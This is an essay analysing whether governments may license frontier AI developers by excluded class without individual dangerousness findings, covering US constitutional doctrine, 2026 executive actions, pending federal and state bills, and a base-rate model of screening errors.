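# Licensing frontier AI developers by excluded class: screening without a finding of individual dangerousness, and its legal validity

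## Licences, excluded classes and findings of dangerousness

A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful. Governments license pilots, pharmacists, banks, casinos and gun owners. Most licensing laws set conditions on how people carry on the activity, and many also bar some people from it altogether. They often do this by excluded class, a group that a statute defines by a fact such as a felony conviction or ownership by a foreign government. The licensing authority must refuse every applicant in the class, without having to decide whether that particular applicant would do any harm.

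Courts in the United States, Europe and Britain have long argued over when governments may refuse licences to a whole class of applicants without finding each one dangerous. The question now applies to artificial intelligence because some researchers and legislators want governments to license frontier developers, the companies and institutions that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists licensing the deployment of such models, and potentially their development, among the options for enforcing safety standards. No United States statute currently requires a licence to train such a model, so anyone asking which developers a government could exclude has to reason from existing licences.

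The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute that governs how American federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence broadly. It covers any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". If Congress made it a crime to train a model without first registering, that registration would therefore be a licence, whatever Congress called it. The Act also counts corporations as persons. This matters because the applicant for an AI licence would nearly always be a company, while the facts that define excluded classes, such as a conviction or a nationality, usually concern the people who own or run it.

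### Three different inquiries

In class screening, an official checks only whether a licence applicant belongs to an excluded class. The check may be laborious, involving fingerprints and shareholder registers, but the answer is either yes or no.

An activity licence depends on how the applicant will carry out the activity. Aircraft certification is a good model. As Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the process, a manufacturer brings a design to the Federal Aviation Administration, and the two sides work out a set of tests. Prototypes then go through load tests on the ground and flights in a wide range of conditions, and the agency approves the design once the results show that it complies with the regulations. The certificate depends on the aeroplane, not on the character of the manufacturer's founder.

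She can instead ask whether this particular applicant is dangerous. An individual dangerousness finding is a decision by a court or official, based on evidence about one applicant, that the applicant is likely to cause serious harm. Federal gun law uses both such findings and class exclusions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) explains. One provision disarms people under certain domestic violence restraining orders, after a judge has determined that they threaten someone's safety. Another disarms anyone who unlawfully uses a controlled substance, without requiring a judge to determine anything about the user first.

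People use "background check" for both practices. An official who looks up whether an applicant has a conviction is screening for a class, but she has started judging the individual once she reads the case file, phones the probation officer and decides what sort of person the applicant is now.

### One founder under four laws

In a hypothetical case, a founder pleaded guilty to fraud ten years ago for showing investors false revenue figures at her first company. She served her sentence and has had no trouble with the law since. Her second company now wants to train a frontier model, and Congress has made it a crime to do so without a licence.

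Under the general American rule, whoever seeks a licence has the burden of proving eligibility, according to USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies*. A particular statute can change this, but the rule often leaves authorities with less to prove than people expect.

Suppose first that the statute denies a licence, without exception, to any company whose director, officer or controlling owner has a fraud conviction. The authority needs to establish two facts, that the conviction exists and that the founder holds one of those positions, and a court record and a company filing are enough. She may dispute these facts by arguing, for example, that the record belongs to someone with the same name, that an appeal court has since quashed the conviction, or that her offence falls outside the statute's definition of fraud. But she may not argue that she has changed, because nothing in the statute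 makes that relevant.

Lawyers who challenge a rule that excludes people for an old conviction call it an irrebuttable presumption, meaning that it treats the conviction as proof of present untrustworthiness and allows no evidence to the contrary. Government lawyers tend to answer that the statute contains no presumption. It attaches a consequence to a conviction, so an applicant who has the conviction has nothing to rebut. The same statutory wording supports both descriptions, and the outcome of a challenge can depend on which one the court accepts.

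In practice, she can resign and sell her shares, and the company can apply again with the same staff, computers and plans. That may be exactly what the legislature wanted if it worried about who would be in charge, but the exclusion does very little to address concerns about what the model might do.

If the scheme includes a waiver, a member of an excluded class can obtain the licence after individual review. The authority's task is no harder than before, but the founder can now bring evidence about herself: the age of the offence, her conduct since, and the outside auditors who check the accounts. She will usually carry the burden of proof, which decides the case when the evidence is thin. If the file contains little more than a ten-year-old conviction, the authority would lose if it had to prove her dangerous, but it will win if she has to prove herself safe. So even a refusal after individual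 review may mean only that she failed to show she is safe, without any finding that she is dangerous.

A third kind of law has no list of excluded classes. The statute provides that the authority "may" license a developer it considers suitable. An official who refuses a licence does not have to prove that the founder belongs to any class or that she is likely to cause harm. He needs a reason that will survive review in court, and that review can be lenient. The founder may argue anything she likes, including her rehabilitation, the quality of her safety staff and the benefits of another competitor in the market. She gets the individual consideration that the flat exclusion denied her, but little protection against the official's misuse of his discretion, because she cannot know in advance what will count, and an official who dislikes her company for another reason can always cite her conviction.

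The fourth law is an activity licence. *Certified Safe* proposes one in detail, under which a developer must obtain a "Training Authorization" before training any model above a high compute threshold. The authorization would specify details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will progress, and verification of agreed safety and security measures. The founder's conviction would be irrelevant under such a law. To refuse her company, the authority would have to identify something missing or inadequate in that package, and the company could respond with better security or evidence.

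An authority that licenses activities still relies on what developers report, and this applicant once went to prison for false reporting. That seems to me the best reason to look at the applicant even under an activity licence, and it is narrower than the idea that people with criminal records are dangerous. It is a stronger reason to check her company's figures more closely than to refuse to read them.

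None of the four laws requires anyone to find that the founder is dangerous before refusing her. A legislature that wanted such a finding would have to require it explicitly.

### How courts look at a refusal

Lawyers call the third law a may-issue law, because the official has discretion to refuse. Under a shall-issue law, the official must grant the licence if the applicant meets the listed conditions. In *NYSRPA v. Bruen* (2022), a case about licences to carry handguns in public, the Supreme Court counted 43 states with shall-issue laws. New York, by contrast, required applicants to show "proper cause". Its courts generally wanted evidence of particular threats to the applicant, and living or working in a high-crime area was not enough. The courts also deferred to the licensing officer's view unless it was "arbitrary and capricious".

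The Court struck down New York's rule but spoke more favourably of shall-issue laws, which it said appeared to hold officials to "narrow, objective, and definite standards" (the passage is reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog). The phrase comes from a 1969 case about parade permits. Requiring a permit is a prior restraint, meaning a rule that can stop expression before it happens, and judges have long distrusted giving officials broad discretion over who may speak. An excluded class avoids that problem because a rule such as "no fraud convictions" is about as definite as a standard can be and leaves the official nothing to decide. But the founder objects to the rule precisely because no official exercised any discretion.

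When a law treats one group worse than another, American courts apply a level of scrutiny, which fixes how strong the government's reason must be and how closely the rule must fit it. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026) sorts the levels by the kind of group involved:

- Rational basis review is the default. The rule must be reasonably related to a legitimate government interest, which is relatively easy to show, though a city's ban on group homes for people with disabilities failed even this test in 1985 because it rested on prejudice.
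- Intermediate scrutiny applies to distinctions of sex, among others. The rule must be substantially related to an important objective, and in 1976 a state's different age limits for selling beer to men and women fell because they had too little to do with traffic safety.
- Strict scrutiny applies to race. The rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and governments rarely manage it; Harvard's racial preferences in admissions failed in 2023.

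People with fraud convictions fall into the default group, so the founder's exclusion would start at the lowest level of judicial scrutiny. Courts demand more of a law that burdens a fundamental right such as free speech, so scrutiny could be stricter if training a model counts as speech. Gun laws now face a separate test based on history, so a gun owner's victory does not carry over directly to a software company. Foreign applicants are harder to place because courts have deferred more to the federal government than to the states on rules about non-citizens.

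She must also choose between a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications, and an as-applied challenge, which attacks its use against one person. According to the Congressional Research Service, the facial challenge in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) to the gun ban for people under restraining orders failed because the ban had some valid applications, including in the defendant's own case. In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), a man who used marijuana about every other day won an as-applied challenge. The Supreme Court held that the government could not prosecute him for having a gun based on that use alone, but the statute stayed in force for other cases.

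The founder would probably prefer the second route, because she would have to argue only for someone with one fraud conviction and ten clean years, not for everyone convicted of fraud. But a court that heard her case would be making the individual judgment that the legislature meant to avoid. If she won, the next applicant with a nine-year-old conviction would want a hearing too.

### What training a frontier model involves

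A model gets its abilities from training, in which a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called "weights". Few organisations can do this at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates of the computing capacity each was using at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of about 600,000 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their capacity, so an authority could check for a licence at the cloud provider as well as at the developer.

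OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the run's length at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Running 100,000 chips continuously costs $540 million for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour, and just over $1 billion for 120 days at $3.50. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days.

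An authority would still have to specify which uses of computing a licence covers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to serving users, and that most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A licence for "the training run" would therefore not cover most of the chips unless the statute defined the term broadly.

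Training a frontier AI model takes far more money and planning than buying a gun over a counter. A run that costs half a billion dollars is planned in advance, so there is time for a hearing before it begins. There are also few enough applicants for officials to read every file, which weakens the common argument that they must screen by class because they cannot assess everyone individually.

The aviation authority, however, can test a prototype, whereas before training there is no AI model to test. Waiting until the model exists carries its own risk. *Certified Safe* points out that the weights amount to a computer file, and a thief who copies it has, for practical purposes, trained the model too. An authority that must decide before training can assess only the plan and the people. The plan is hard to assess because, as Anderljung and colleagues warn, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.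 The authority may therefore be tempted to look at the people, and the quickest way to do that is to check them against a list of excluded classes, which would include the founder with the ten-year-old conviction. This raises the question of when the law may refuse a whole class without judging the individual.

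## What governments require and propose to require of frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, no American government screens frontier developers by class, because none requires them to hold a licence. The founder with the fraud conviction could start training a frontier model if she could raise the money and rent the chips. Some states would make her publish safety documents, and federal officials might ask to see the model before she released it, but neither would have a rule that depended on her conviction.

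The Trump administration has nonetheless held up the release of two companies' models this year, and several bills are pending in Congress. Nearly all of these measures concern the model and the safety work around it, and the developer's identity matters in only a few places.

### Licensing proposals before 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues published their proposals that July. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a short framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, on conditions such as testing before release and reporting incidents afterwards. These were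 all proposals for activity licences. They addressed what a model might do once built, and none listed people who would be barred from building one.

Congress did not enact any of this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a narrower bill that the same two senators introduced in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to give the Department of Energy code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying.

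The administration sent mixed signals about approvals. When President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he spoke of the need for "a central source of approval" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that officials began to plan some form of review before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials publicly compared the review to an "FDA for AI".

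### The June order and what followed

The order that Trump signed on June 2 was much milder than that comparison suggests. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to pick those partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for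 new models.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

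OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested this, and Altman publicly called it "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for but did not publish the text, according to the Center for American Progress.

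By September the White House was talking about self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises a one-page accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with Trump on September 29. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and board oversight. Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and on October 4 he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, to coordinate federal policy.

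The accord has since gained a deadline. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from iDNES.cz, says the companies committed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the Super Intelligence Force set December 31 as a deadline. The two accounts differ on who chose the date, and the same uncertainty applies to the arrangement as a whole.

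### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though it concedes that no single step did. In its view, the government now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it. Hashim and colleagues seem to agree, since they describe a bill that would require approval before release as formalising the administration's current approach. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) more cautiously calls the June order voluntary in form, while noting how much institutional machinery it builds.

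According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Trump has said that the government can look for bad conduct with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, says companies are mainly responsible for testing, but he also says in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government will not simply wait for them to report that they have done it.

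Licensing in the strict sense requires a legal barrier. Anthropic faced one between June 12 and June 30, but OpenAI did not. No published rule made it unlawful for OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 on June 26, yet the company held back. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes that plausible, but a company that sells to the government and expects to be regulated by it has other reasons to cooperate.

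The same critics call the export controls a stark contradiction of the June order, which is a fair complaint about policy but fails as a legal argument. The disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a statute that the order did not change. Another clause of the order gives no one an enforceable right under it, so OpenAI could not have relied on the disclaimer in court.

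"De facto licensing" accurately describes the pressure on developers but not their legal position, and this matters most to a developer that officials turn down. Even under a loose may-issue statute, a refused applicant has a written decision and a law to measure it against, whereas OpenAI had only a request. If the officials had objected to a company's owners rather than its model, no published rule would have required them to say so.

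There is no good evidence that the June controls screened developers by excluded class without a finding of individual dangerousness. The controls named two models, and the stated concern about Mythos was hacking. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have imposed the same controls, but it distrusts this one because of its ongoing dispute with Anthropic, including the attempt to designate the company a supply chain risk.

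Officials screen customers rather than developers when they help select the trusted partners who get a model early. The June order gives no criteria for that choice beyond promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The think tank worries that one political party's national committee might qualify while the other's does not.

### The federal bills

Congress has passed no federal AI safety law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

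| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What a developer would need | Grounds for stopping it | Excluded class of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | In committee | A disclosure statement on file | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model | None |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Democratic revision | Independent evaluation | A dangerous model | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Approval before release | A dangerous model | None reported |
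| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing before any deployment | Failure to meet safety standards, or unacceptable danger | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New bill | No permission available | The system meets the definition | None, since the ban covers everyone |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | A federal charter | Not yet specified in full | Companies in certain other businesses |

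The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The registration provision in its July text is the closest the bill comes to a licence. Under it, a "large frontier developer" may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The term covers a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

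This registration may well count as a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition. It would be an unusual one, because the bill gives the official who receives the statement no ground for rejecting it. The developer only has to file the statement and pay, whereas even a shall-issue gun law requires someone to check that the applicant meets the conditions.

The form does ask who owns the company. A privately held developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50 percent or more, so a foreign government with 30 percent of a listed company would not appear. The bill does not list nationality or criminal record among the required contents, so the founder would enter her name as an owner without having to disclose her conviction. Still, if Congress later added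 a list of exclusions, the regulator would already have much of the information it needed to screen by class.

The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day. Over a 120-day training run, that comes to $1.2 million, which is trivial beside a training cost of up to $1 billion. But the same section also sets a general penalty of up to $1 million a day and lets the Attorney General seek an injunction. A government lawyer would surely argue that both apply.

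The July text is much stricter about who may audit a developer than about who may be one. The largest developers must hire a verification organisation that holds a federal licence, and an applicant for that licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. For the separate annual compliance audit, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This rule is a small-scale form of class screening, because it excludes an auditor without any finding that the auditor would bias its report.

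To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce must find in writing that its development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, on a preliminary determination. The developer may demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

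This is close to a finding of individual dangerousness, except that it concerns a model and what its developer is doing with it. An order can still exclude a class of people, because it may restrict development or use by "particular persons or categories of persons". The Secretary could presumably bar contractors without a security clearance from working on a model, for example, but she would first have to find the model dangerous.

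The section would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Whether that would have prevented the June export controls depends on the reason officials gave for them, since officials could avoid the procedure by citing a different reason.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. The revised bill would keep state laws that protect the public more strongly and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July text instead blocked states from imposing new obligations in several areas. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three leading proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

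Of these bills, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would most clearly create a licensing system. Independent organisations would evaluate an advanced model, and the developer would then need approval to release it. The developer could finish training the model without approval, because the requirement applies to its release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would intervene earlier in development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the inputs to development, which could directly restrict a training run. Most of these measures would start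 only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Their comparison describes powers over dangerous models in all three bills and mentions no class of developer that any of them would exclude.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported when they announced the proposal that their summary defined the term as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the government. The bill they then introduced, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits and would pause advanced development, according to the magazine Reason in November 2026. The bill would ban a class of systems for every developer,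 whatever its record, so there would be no applicants to screen.

Of the federal proposals covered here, only Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would screen developers by class. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and smaller companies would apply to a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that a chartered company could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

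On a plain reading, Google and Meta would fall into the excluded class on the day the law took effect, without any finding that owning a search engine, for example, makes a company's models more dangerous. The rule is based on market power, and unlike someone excluded for a conviction, a company could leave the class by selling a business. But a charter would depend on a vote in Congress, which makes it a highly discretionary form of licence, and a large company could meet every structural condition and still be refused. The framework does not define "AI company" or explain how the limits apply to corporate groups, and the number of current developers it would exclude depends on those details.

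Other proposals set no conditions on who the developer is. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, could halt a model. Anthropic was subject to a halt without a judge's order in June, so it has an obvious interest in requiring one. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft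 "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). According to Tam's legal survey of the new rules, *United States*, California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

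California's statute does not require developers to register or disclose their owners. New York's, as amended in 2026, requires large developers to file with an office in the state's financial regulator a statement that identifies their principal owners. The registration provision in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, closely resembles New York's, and neither attaches any consequence to who the owners are.

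A state could try to go further and license training itself. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked most such licensing, because it bars states from requiring developers to obtain registration, accreditation or "other approval" as a condition of development where the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision would allow such licensing, at least under state laws stricter than the federal one.

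### Why a licence would need a new statute

A president could direct an agency to license frontier training only if an existing statute gave the agency that power. The Administrative Procedure Act forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue a substantive rule except within the power Congress has delegated to it. Two lines of Supreme Court cases make it harder to find that power in existing statutes.

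A training licence could be challenged under the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization", and that a plausible reading of vague words is not enough. The Court rejected the agency's plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, partly because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact similar programmes. A training licence would govern one of the largest industries in the country, and a challenger could cite the licensing bills that Congress has considered and not passed.

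The other is *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. This would limit class screening under the FRONTIER Act's registration clause, which lets the Under Secretary prescribe the "form and manner" of the disclosure statement. If she used that clause to refuse statements from any company with a convicted fraudster among its owners, a court would look for the best reading of the clause, which is very unlikely to let her exclude companies. Before 2024 her lawyers could at least have argued that the words were ambiguous and her reading reasonable. Congress can still delegate that choice openly. If a statute said that she "may by rule define classes of ineligible owners", a court would police the limits of the delegation and otherwise respect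 her decision.

Export control is the strongest of the existing powers, as Anthropic learned in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before someone sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department could therefore stop a laboratory from giving foreign employees access to a model's weights, without asking whether any of them is a spy. Since a model offered online reaches users everywhere, a rule restricting foreigners' access can cause Americans to lose access too. Congress also exempted the department's decisions under the Act from ordinary judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which leaves a developer mainly with constitutional claims. But the statute governs transfers, so an American company does not export anything if it trains a model in the United States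 with American staff and does not share it.

The Defense Production Act gives weaker support for licensing. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report large training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A power to collect information does not obviously include a power to refuse permission, and under the major questions doctrine courts should not stretch it to include one. Emergency economic powers have a similar weakness. They cover foreign transactions, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a statute allowing the President to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs, though only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine.

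The government can also refuse to buy a company's models, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers. The founder might lose a federal contract over her record, or face a lawsuit if she falsified her figures again, but neither power could stop her from training a model. A legislature that wants to keep people with fraud convictions out of frontier development will have to exclude them by statute and defend its choice of class.

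## Why exclude a class instead of judging each applicant: base rates and errors

A legislature that excludes a class knows it will turn away some harmless people. Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that the harm is grave, that predicting individual conduct is unreliable or very expensive, that members of the class cause the harm more often than other people, and that a fixed rule leaves less room for an official's prejudices. American courts often uphold quite imprecise classes, so a weak version of this argument can win a case. Whether the exclusion is sensible is a separate question that depends mostly on base rates and error rates.

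The risk of grave harm is a reason to take precautions with every applicant, but it is a reason to refuse a particular class of applicants only if that class is more likely than others to cause the harm.

### Generalising about a class

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, wrote a book defending the use of generalisations about groups. In a draft chapter, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), he discusses generalisations that are "non-spurious but non-universal", meaning they hold for the class as a whole but not for every member. His favourite example is the pit bull. According to Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, pit bulls made up 1 percent of American dogs but accounted for 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, yet almost no pit bull killed anyone, so an owner who says his own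 dog is gentle is probably right.

Such owners want officials to judge each dog by its behaviour. Jason's *Book Review of Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* summarises Schauer's reply. Testing every dog is expensive, and waiting for an attack is worse. Even a tester who shows the dog a child-like doll is generalising, because she assumes that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children. An official who reads an applicant's case file generalises in much the same way when she predicts what this person will do from how people with similar files have behaved.

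People also tend to trust evidence about an individual more than its accuracy warrants. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at night in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could prove that only one company had a licence to run buses on that route, but the court refused to let a jury consider the case without "direct" evidence. Schauer argues that the same court would almost certainly have let the case go to a jury if she had claimed to have seen the company's name through fog, without her glasses, from 300 feet away. That testimony might well have been less reliable than the licensing record.

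### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a licence and 100 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 1 percent. A class of 500 applicants contains 30 of the dangerous ones, so 6 percent of the class is dangerous, compared with about 0.7 percent of everyone else. If the authority excludes the class, it refuses 470 harmless people and still licenses 70 dangerous ones. Supporters and opponents of the exclusion can both cite accurate figures, since members of the class are about eight times as likely as other applicants to be dangerous, but 94 percent of them are harmless.

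Suppose instead that an examiner interviews all 10,000 applicants and correctly judges 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 80 percent of the harmless ones. She refuses 80 dangerous people, far more than the class rule does, but she also refuses 1,980 harmless ones, so fewer than 4 percent of the people she refuses are dangerous. If she were right 90 percent of the time, that share would rise to just over 8 percent, which is better than the class rule achieves, though she would still refuse 990 harmless people. A legislature that calls individual prediction "poor" should therefore specify how accurate it believes prediction to be.

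To choose between these errors, the authority has to compare their costs. Let p be the chance that an applicant will cause harm if licensed, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit that everyone loses when the authority refuses a harmless applicant. Refusing an applicant avoids an expected harm of pH and gives up an expected benefit of (1 − p)B. Refusal is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

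p/(1 − p) > B/H

The left side is the odds that the applicant is dangerous.

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Odds of danger | If B/H is 1/50 | If B/H is 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class | 30 | 470 | About 1/16 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Everyone else | 70 | 9,430 | About 1/135 | License | Refuse |

Excluding this class and no one else makes sense only when the harm is between about 16 and 135 times the benefit. At 50 times, for example, it avoids 30 harms, equal to 1,500 benefits, and gives up 470 benefits. The authority should refuse nobody if the harm is only ten times the benefit, and everyone if it is 1,000 times, because then even people outside the class are too risky.

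This is a problem for the argument that the risk of catastrophe justifies class screening. As H grows, class membership matters less than the fact that 70 dangerous applicants outside the class get licences. When the stakes are very high, the authority does better to control the activity, because safeguards work even if nobody knows which applicants are dangerous. If safeguards prevented nine harms in ten, an expected harm of 1,000B would fall to 100B. The authority could then license the 9,500 applicants outside the class and still refuse the 500 in it, so class screening would be useful again, but only as a supplement to the safeguards.

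The authority can also combine class screening with individual review. If the examiner who is right 80 percent of the time reviewed only the 500 class members, and was just as accurate with them, she would correctly clear 376 harmless people and mistakenly clear 6 dangerous ones. The odds that someone she cleared is dangerous would be about 1/63, so at a B/H of 1/50 the authority should license the people she clears. This arithmetic supports a waiver, leaving aside the cost of the reviews.

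The formula adds up the losses of harmless applicants regardless of who bears them, and under a class rule the same people bear them all. According to Jason, Schauer opposes using Middle Eastern ethnicity to screen air passengers, even though he accepts that it would make screening more effective, partly because the burden would fall on one group of young men. Jason finds this unconvincing and thinks Schauer undercounts the lives at stake. American law is closer to Schauer's view. Starr (2023) points out in *Statistical Discrimination* that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let group statistics excuse otherwise illegal discrimination.

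### Rules, standards and official bias

The economic analysis of law has a related debate about when lawmakers should settle the details. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines a rule as a law whose content is fixed in advance and a standard as one whose content is decided when someone applies it to a case. "No fraud conviction in the past ten years" is a rule, and "a suitable person" is a standard. A rule costs more to write, because the legislature has to do the research first, while a standard costs more each time someone uses it. Rules therefore tend to cost less overall when the same question comes up thousands of times.

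Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate choice from whether to give officials discretion, but critics of class rules often confuse the two. If a ban on everyone with a fraud conviction excludes too many harmless people, the legislature can limit it to recent convictions, or to frauds above a certain sum, without giving officials any discretion. The complaint is about the rule's crudeness, so a more detailed rule would answer much of it.

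A fixed rule leaves an official no room for favouritism, but there can still be bias in the facts it relies on or in the choice of class. Arrest records partly reflect where the police look, and a legislature can choose a class because its members are unpopular. In the worked example, a legislature's prejudice could make all 500 refusals unfair, whereas a prejudiced examiner could affect some of the 10,000 decisions.

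### What applicants are owed as individuals

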